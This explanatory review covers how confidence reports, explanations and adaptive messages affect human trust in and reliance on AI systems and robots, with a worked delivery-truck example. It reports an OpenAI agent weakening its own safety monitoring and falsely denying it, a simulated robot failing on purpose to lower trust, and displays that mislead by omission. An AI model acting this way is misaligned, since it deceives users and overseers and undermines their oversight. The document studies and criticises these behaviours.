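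A numerical estimate has the opposite weakness, because people must decide for themselves what success rate is acceptable. One participant in the household study wrote that an estimated success rate below 70% "felt iffy". That cutoff ignores the consequences of failure, which are different when the robot is carrying a vase than when it is carrying a sponge.

Colour can suggest more than the designer intends, as the green icon in the password manager pilot may have done. Movement seems to affect trust strongly, since the robots' driving changed people's ratings so much. But it usually comes too late for a dispatch decision, because a truck whose hesitation at a junction makes the supervisor nervous is already on the road.

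### When the report is free text

Agents built on language models mostly report in ordinary sentences. An agent may write that it is 95% sure of an answer, but the model generates that figure as part of its text, and the figure need not come from any calculation like the truck's. Only checking the agent's answers against the facts can show whether such figures are reliable.

Early results showed that models judged their own accuracy poorly. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had models answer very hard academic questions and give a confidence between 0% and 100% for each answer. GPT-4o got only about 3% right but typically gave high confidence, and the other models were also badly overconfident. The test makes the problem look worse than it is in everyday use because it includes only questions that leading models had failed. Much stronger models have since replaced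 those tested.

Developers' scoring methods may be part of the reason models guess instead of admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally capable one that admits its doubts. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

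A model with good internal estimates of whether its answers are right can still mislead people by how it words them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to them internally. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident though the answers were no better. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the internal probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

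Small differences in how a system expresses doubt can affect how often people agree with it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a simulated AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with first-person doubts like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubts such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

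These studies concern answers that somebody can look up. An agent's account of its own actions is harder to check, because there may have been no other observer. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that an OpenAI agent weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Anyone who depends on an agent's account therefore needs evidence that the agent did not write and cannot alter, such as logs from a separate program.

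## How explanations change trust and reliance

Even a truthful explanation of a system's action can lead users to rely on the system at the wrong times. They may feel reassured just because an explanation exists, or find it as convincing when the system is wrong as when it is right. Checking the explanation may take more effort than they can spare. It may also reveal a flaw that discourages them from using a system that usually works well. Researchers have found evidence of each problem, mostly in experiments where people make decisions after receiving a computer's advice.

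### Explaining an aid's mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, reported three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With help from an automated aid, the students decided whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

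Explaining why an autonomous system failed can make the failure seem excusable. If a supervisor learns that an autonomous truck got stuck on loose gravel, the failure may look like bad luck, even though the gravel may still be there the next day. The explanation is useful only if it helps the supervisor predict when the truck will get stuck again.

Trust and reliance did not always change together. Israelsen and Ahmed also note that, in the same research, feedback on the aid's performance tended to raise students' trust ratings, but the students' behaviour did not reflect those ratings.

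### Explanations without content

In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

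In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with an IT background, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations, and another saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. The third group saw empty explanations, such as one saying the recommendation would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

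| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row is the most worrying, because people who had learned nothing about the algorithm were at least as likely to feel that they understood it. But the groups were very small, and choosing the salad was not clearly a mistake, since the mother had said she would put up with some if it made enough difference. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones and with none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

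Empty or false explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and showed some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI system's predictions. Fewer of those who saw these explanations followed the AI than of those who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People may be harder to sway about a pop song, which they have their own opinion about, than about a meal plan for somebody else.

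A poor explanation can also make a good system look worse than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. This could lead to disuse. Suppose the truck recognises stop signs almost perfectly, but partly by the bolts on the post. A faithful explanation would highlight the bolts, and the supervisor might stop using a system that had made hardly any mistakes. That could be an overreaction, or it could be wise if the council is about to fit new posts.

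### Right and wrong advice

Early experiments often found that explanations improved people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not they understand it better.

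Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

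On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which raised accuracy when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, it also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

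The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less. The LSAT explanations may also have been unusually persuasive, because a researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

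When the AI's confidence was low, the team also showed people evidence for its second most likely answer. This made them less inclined to agree with doubtful advice but not significantly more accurate, perhaps because somebody who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best version of these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

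### The cost of checking

Some researchers blamed these results on biases that make people defer to a machine. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from checking. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many will do neither and accept the answer.

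The truck example shows why that can be reasonable. On a dry morning, a check that predicted every failure would raise the depot's average profit from 0.36 to 0.94, because the truck would stay at the depot whenever it would otherwise get stuck. The check is worth at most the difference, 0.58. If the supervisor's time for the check cost the depot 1, the supervisor should skip it and accept that about six trips in 100 will fail.

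Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When a suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

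In the first study, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Mazes that large are hard to solve alone, so following a highlighted path saves a lot of effort.

The second study gave people the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no different from having no explanation. The third study made mistakes very easy to see by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 people, who saw three wrong suggestions each, so overreliance might not be zero in a larger group.

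In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

These results are good evidence against the idea that people always defer to explanations. But in the mazes, unusually, every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake in its explanation. An explanation for a wrong LSAT answer may contain no obvious flaw, and finding a subtle one can take as long as answering the question. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 17% of people said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning about reviews, but only 2% said they did this for LSAT questions.

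Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures, called *cognitive forcing functions*, reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, nevertheless favours such measures, arguing that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

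### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly confirmed that explanations raise trust more reliably than they improve decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This correlation does not show that the trust was deserved. An earlier meta-analysis of performance found that seeing the AI's prediction helped people, but adding an explanation gave no further benefit.

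*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) helps explain how more trust can leave performance unchanged. It studied an assistant that explains an AI system's advice in conversation. People with more trust in the system were more likely to change a wrong answer when the advice was correct, but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong.

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

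The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but they led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, accuracy did not fall as the explanations became more persuasive. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

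*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved decisions, but not by helping people spot mistakes. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together, and its overall advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the two separate assessments, written explanations, or both.

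| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by a small but statistically significant amount. But people would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer, and they improved mainly by accepting more of them. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, moving from the first row to the last would lower the number of right decisions.

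The separate assessments led people to follow the overall advice more often when the assessments agreed with each other, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Participants could hardly have known this, and agreement between two sources is often good evidence, but two assessments by the same model can contain the same mistake.

Other studies suggest that explanations help when people can compare them with the case in front of them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have to be different for the system to decide otherwise. For the truck, such an explanation might read, "The truck would stay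 in if its chance of getting stuck at a junction were anywhere above 3.2% per attempt." Explanations that gave a range like this increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The advantage of the ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case. A supervisor who cannot find out today's chance of getting stuck would likewise gain little from knowing the limit.

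### Robots and automated vehicles

Most of this evidence comes from advice on a screen, but research on robots has similar findings. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot and assume the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They overtrusted the robot whether it disclosed more or less about how it worked. Many who suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else were still likely to do what it recommended.

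Mistaken explanations can reduce people's trust in a system and their willingness to rely on it. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, reported in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), errors in some of the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less willing to leave the driving to it, less satisfied with the explanation and less confident in the car's driving ability.

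A car that brakes correctly for a cyclist but displays "Braking for a pedestrian" has still driven well. Whether passengers should trust its driving less depends on what caused the wrong message. If the software that controls the brakes misclassified the cyclist as a pedestrian, it may predict the cyclist's next move badly. If a separate program wrote the message and got it wrong, the error is little reason to take the wheel. Passengers usually can't tell which happened.

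### More trust and fewer right decisions

Suppose the truck's software uses its dry-road model in all weather, so it recommends departure every morning. Over 100 mornings, the road is dry on 80 and wet on 20. The right decision is to send the truck out only when the road is dry.

At first the display shows only "Departure recommended". The supervisor can see the weather and sends the truck out on 72 of the dry mornings and 6 of the wet ones. The designer then adds the software's actual reason for the recommendation: "The main road gives a 94% chance of delivery." Impressed by the figure, the supervisor now sends the truck out on 76 dry mornings and 14 wet ones. The supervisor's trust rating, out of ten, rises from 8 to 9 on dry mornings and from 5 to 7 on wet ones.

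If *x* is the share of dry mornings on which the truck goes out, and *y* the share of wet mornings on which it stays in, the share of right decisions is

0.8*x* + 0.2*y*.

Without the reason, the result is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. With the reason, it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82.

| Over 100 mornings | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 7.4 | 8.6 |
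| Right decisions | 86 | 82 |
| Average total profit | 21 | 16 |

The explanation does most of its harm on wet mornings. The supervisor already sent the truck out on most dry mornings, so there were few of those decisions left to change. The number of right decisions falls by only four, but profit falls by a quarter because a mistaken dispatch in the rain loses more money than a correct one on a dry road earns.

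### Whether a faithful explanation is enough

The reason on the display was *faithful*, meaning it accurately reflected how the system reached its decision. One view is that designers owe users only a faithful explanation. On this view, what users then feel or do is up to them, and a designer who adjusts an explanation to produce a certain level of trust is manipulating them.

Part of this view is well supported. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in arguing that faithfulness needs its own test, because a convincing explanation may be false. It cites research showing that some methods produce the same explanations even after researchers replace a model's trained weights with random numbers. Those explanations cannot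 be about what the model learned, but a user would have no way of noticing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns that a plausible explanation can hide the real reasons for a prediction. The nutrition app suggests that designers who aimed only for trust could often get it with a sentence that explains nothing.

But faithfulness alone does not protect the user. As *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, which is what happened with the truck in the rain. Faithfulness also does not determine which of several faithful explanations to show. In the maze experiments, the written directions and the highlighted line described the same path equally accurately, yet people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted line. A designer who chooses between such forms without considering their effect on users may well choose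 the worse one.

It is also unclear what faithfulness requires. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the common measures are each based on a different reading of what an explanation claims, and that whether a measure is suitable depends on how people will use the explanation. For instance, the truck's reason faithfully describes the calculation, but whether it should also mention the dry-road assumption depends on the decision the supervisor has to make.

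*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. This is a sensible way to catch explanations that have nothing to do with the system, but an explanation that passes is not necessarily enough for deciding when to rely on the system. The truck's supervisor can already predict that the software will recommend departure tomorrow, but needs to know whether the recommendation will be right. Bansal and colleagues similarly warn that testing whether people can guess a model's output may be misleading about how well they will decide with its help.

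Manipulation is a strong objection to explanations designed to increase trust, but a much weaker one to choosing, from several faithful explanations, the one that leads to the most right decisions. Bansal and colleagues argue for explanations that inform people instead of merely convincing them, so that people can quickly see when to be suspicious of the AI's reasoning. In their example, the explanation showed that a medical model treated a history of asthma as *lowering* the risk of dying from pneumonia. Experts who saw this suspected that the model had learned a misleading pattern, and they rightly trusted it less.

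To compare explanations in this way, a designer must count decisions separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. The depot could try this by adding "if the road is dry" to the truck's message, which the supervisor can check by looking out of the window. If the truck then stayed at the depot on more wet mornings and still went out on dry ones, the new wording would be better, even if the supervisor's average trust rating fell.

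## Assurances that adapt to the user

Adding "if the road is dry" to the truck's message might stop one supervisor from sending it out in the rain, but make no difference to another who distrusts the truck and keeps it parked even on dry days. A system could adapt its message to the person reading it. It would have to estimate how much the user trusts it, predict what the user would do after each possible message, and show the message with the best expected result.

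### Trust as a hidden state

Engineers usually treat adapting assurances to the user as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the system cannot observe part of the state. Here the hidden part is the user's trust, which the system has to infer from what the user does.

| Part of the problem | For the truck's display |
|---|---|
| State | Whether the road is wet, and whether the supervisor's trust is high or low (hidden) |
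| Observations | Whether the supervisor sends the truck out, and perhaps how long the decision takes |
| Actions | The messages the display can show |
| Reward | The depot's profit, less the cost of the supervisor's time |

The system also needs a model that predicts how the supervisor's trust changes after each message and trip, and another that predicts what the supervisor will do at each level of trust.

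Suppose that on dry mornings a supervisor with high trust sends the truck out 95% of the time, and one with low trust 40% of the time. The software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the supervisor sends the truck out, the probability of high trust rises to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70.

If the supervisor keeps it in, the probability falls to about 0.08.

The next morning it rains, and a dispatch would lose 0.83 on average. The display can show a short warning, "Wet road", or a full message with the truck's chance of delivery in rain and the 90% threshold. Reading the full message takes time that costs the depot 0.2. After the short warning, a supervisor with high trust would still send the truck out half the time, and one with low trust 10% of the time. After the full message, either would do so 10% of the time. If *b* is the probability of high trust, the average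 losses are

short warning: 0.83 × [0.5*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)] = 0.083 + 0.332*b*

full message: 0.83 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.283.

The full message is better when *b* is above about 0.60, so the display should show it to the supervisor who sent the truck out yesterday and show the short warning to the one who kept it in. A complete solution would also account for how today's message affects the supervisor's trust on later mornings.

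The estimate of trust can easily be wrong. If the truck stayed in yesterday because the customer cancelled, that had nothing to do with trust, but the software would still lower its estimate and might then leave out the figures the supervisor needed.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines formal specifications with a model of a human partner's hidden trust in a robot. The partner may take over when trust is low. Any guarantee about the robot's plan assumes that the model of the person is right, which is usually much harder to establish than how well brakes work.

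### A robot that raises or lowers trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the robot adapts its actions instead of its messages. A robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a human partner can let it continue or step in and move the object by hand. The team earns 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass, and scores nothing when the person steps in.

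The researchers learned their model of trust from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it tended to fall further when it had been high.

They then compared two robots, neither of which ever dropped anything. One ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass, which many people stopped it from moving. The other used the trust model and started with the bottles, where people had little to lose by letting it try. The 201 people online intervened 54% less on the can and 31% less on the glass when the robot used the trust model. Among 20 people working with a real arm, nobody stopped that robot from moving the can, and people intervened 71% less on the glass. In both groups, teams scored significantly higher with the robot that used the trust model. But a robot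 programmed to take the bottles first and the glass last, with no model of trust, might have done as well.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try loses the team 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. This robot reaches for the can first to find out how trusting the person is. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails to pick up the bottles, so that the person will trust it less and take over when it reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that maximised trust.

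More trust was therefore worse for the team. But the robot lowered trust by misleading the person about its skill with bottles. It could not speak, and the model represented trust as a single number for all objects. A robot that could say "I usually drop wine glasses" could correct the one wrong belief.

### Displays that vary how much they reveal

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) adapted the amount of information on a display. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings on each mission, choosing light or heavy armour for each. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time.

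The simplest display gave the robot's finding and its recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers used data from 196 people to model two hidden states, trust and workload. They inferred trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to decide.

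Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested displays that adapted to these estimates. The fullest display, which always showed the images, produced the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive displays fell between the simplest and fullest ones on both measures. Designers could choose the balance between decision quality and speed by changing the weight each had in the reward. With equal weights, the software never showed the images. With more weight on quality, it showed them when it estimated that trust was very high.

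The payoffs help explain why the images were useful. Half the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot recommended light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Light armour then added 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who saw only the recommendation would have done best to wear heavy armour every time. Participants could not work this out, because they did not know how often the robot was wrong.

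The fitted model's hidden trust state may reveal little about a person's attitude to the robot, because it is almost the same as the person's choice. People in the "high trust" state followed the recommendation 98% of the time, and those in the "low trust" state rejected it more than 99% of the time.

### Intervening when people trust too much or too little

A simpler method avoids modelling trust in detail. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) say that a person overtrusts a system when they rely on it even though they would be more reliable themselves. They tested the method with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph of the road themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a thunderstorm,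 while people were right more than 80% of the time in both.

During the storm, the software warned participants who chose automatic inspection if they had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups received a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the words "This choice might not be a good idea". A control group received no warning. Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability throughout.

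In the storm, people in the control group inspected only 22% of the checkpoints themselves, not significantly more than in good weather. People given the written warning inspected 63%. They were also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without, scoring 0.92 on a standard measure of sensitivity, compared with 0.38 for the control group. Their overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 60%, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The researchers analysed only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time.

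At the depot, then, a correct figure in the corner of the screen may not be enough, and a warning at the moment of a bad decision may work better. But Okamura and Yamada set the weather and the drone's reliability themselves, so their software could identify when relying on the drone was a mistake. The truck's software would need a way to detect rain.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, also responded to undertrust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions. Each participant answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each one. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40%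 otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and made decisions up to 20% more accurate. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance. But the assistant depended on people repeatedly reporting how much they trusted it. None of the methods the researchers tried for predicting trust from the interactions alone could reliably identify when it was high or low.

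*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method for deciding whether to show a person a confidence figure. It predicts how likely the person is to rely on the system with and without the figure, and compares the two.

Teams can also deal with too little trust by means other than messages. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams monitor trust during a mission and keep it high enough for the job. If trust is too low, the team can raise it or reduce the amount needed by giving a person more control of the robot. For example, a depot could have someone steer the truck remotely through a flooded junction, which might get the delivery done without having to persuade the supervisor.

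### What to say after a failure

These methods are tested most when the system fails, because a system designed to keep its user's trust may make excuses. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this in a simulated hospital. On each of 60 trials, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, while also doing a counting task. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own, and after a failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The team recruited 19 people online and used the data from 16 to fit a model in which trust was either high or low.

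| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, such as "I didn't make a mistake" | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation, with what staff had done or were doing about it | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and a promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at maintaining high trust but did nothing to restore low trust. Among the messages, a long explanation was best at restoring it, but a successful delivery did more, with a 0.21 chance of turning low trust into high. These estimates are rough. Even if all 16 people had always let the robot deliver alone, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, and the gap between 0.88 and 0.83 would amount to three failures. Each trial also used a robot with a different name, so a robot that promised to do better never came back, which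 may have weakened the promises.

The payoffs make denial's success look worse. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered alone, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered it themselves. At a 75% success rate, relying on the robot earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering earned, though the points don't account for the effort of steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for relying on it to earn as much as steering, so a message that kept trust high mostly kept people making the less profitable choice.

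Apologies can also raise trust without giving people any reason to expect better performance. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks like those on a building site. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's communication, and ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is fairly sensible, because an apology may show courtesy without fixing the cause of the failure.

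An explanation may help more when the robot has not failed. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to give immediate help. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time when the robot did.

### The same software with a different reward

Suppose it is raining at the depot and the truck's software can show one of two messages. The supervisor will send the truck out if the message is "Verified" and keep it in if the message is "0.82 in rain". Both messages are true, since an engineer did verify the truck using the dry-road model.

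| Message | Supervisor's decision | Depot's average profit | Trips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | Send it out | −0.83 | 1 |
| "0.82 in rain" | Keep it in | 0 | 0 |

Software rewarded for the depot's profit shows the supervisor "0.82 in rain", while software rewarded for the number of trips shows "Verified". The two programs could otherwise be identical, and both could have a perfect model of the supervisor. The better that model is, the more reliably the second program gets the truck onto a wet road. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a manufacturer that charges by the trip trains the display to increase use.

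Rewarding trust has a similar fault, because a system can gain trust without becoming more useful. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) compared two robots that helped people solve puzzles. One adapted its conversation to the user, with encouragement and sympathy, and the other gave only basic help. In the main analysis of 24 people, the adaptive robot scored 67 out of 100 for trust and the basic one scored 39, with no reliable difference in how accurately people solved the puzzles. The adaptive robot also gave helpful guidance more often, so it may have earned some of the extra trust. But a reward based on trust ratings would not distinguish trust gained through guidance from trust gained through encouragement and sympathy.

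*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a car that repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. The software estimates whether the driver expects the car to give way, and a single setting changes how it uses that estimate. The setting ranges from making the car's intentions easy to predict to keeping the driver unsure, so that the driver will be cautious and let the car in.

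Thirty people each drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, merging 20 times with each. They learned to exploit the predictable car and gave way to it less than to the unpredictable one, but they trusted it more, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 2. The third version switched between the two behaviours. Drivers gave way to it about as much as to the unpredictable car and gave it a median trust rating of 3. Human drivers also bluff when they merge, and a car is of little use if other drivers never let it in. But the switching car gains its advantage by being harder to predict, whereas a soft assurance should make a car easier for its user to predict.

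Calibration gives people better grounds for judging a system, which brings their reliance closer to what its performance warrants, whereas manipulation changes what people do by bypassing that judgement. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a message would still work if the user knew why the software had chosen it. "0.82 in rain" passes this test, but "Verified" fails, because a supervisor who knew that the software had left out the rain figure to get the truck dispatched would ask for it. The robot that drops bottles on purpose also fails, even though its team scores more points.

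### Limits on adaptive messages

An obvious limit is to allow only true messages. Mangalindan and colleagues take this position on denial, which they consider acceptable when the robot was not at fault but not as a way to shift the blame. The limit rules out lies but allows "Verified" in the rain, because a true statement can mislead by what it omits. It also doesn't clearly cover actions, such as deliberately failing to pick up a bottle.

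Designers can also reward the software only for the results of users' decisions, not for trust or use. This would stop it from displaying "Verified" in the rain, but it can reward false statements that improve results. Suppose 10% of supervisors would send the truck out after reading "0.82 in rain", but only 2% after reading "0.60 in rain". The average loss is 0.083 with the true figure and 0.017 with the false one, so software rewarded only for profit would understate the truck's chances. Somebody also has to decide whose results count, since the depot's profit does not include harm to a cyclist whom the truck might hit.

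Finally, the system can disclose that it adapts its messages, but this does not tell people what they would have seen otherwise. Adaptation can also change how people interpret a message. A supervisor who has learned that the full message appears on bad mornings may take a short warning as a sign that today is not so bad, when the software displayed it only because it estimated that the supervisor's trust was low. Knowing about the adaptation might help the supervisor avoid this mistake, or might lead them to ignore the display.

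These limits work better together, since requiring truth rules out the false 0.60 and rewarding profit discourages "Verified". But software that obeys all of them can still use the dry-road model in the rain, and a good model of the supervisor then only makes its mistaken 94% more persuasive.

A more cautious design would show every supervisor the same facts each morning: the chance of delivery, the weather it assumes and the 90% threshold. The software would adapt only what it adds to them, such as a warning or a pause before dispatch. Okamura and Yamada's drone worked much like this, because its reliability stayed on the screen whether or not a warning appeared. The software could still influence the supervisor through emphasis and timing, but not by hiding the rain figure.
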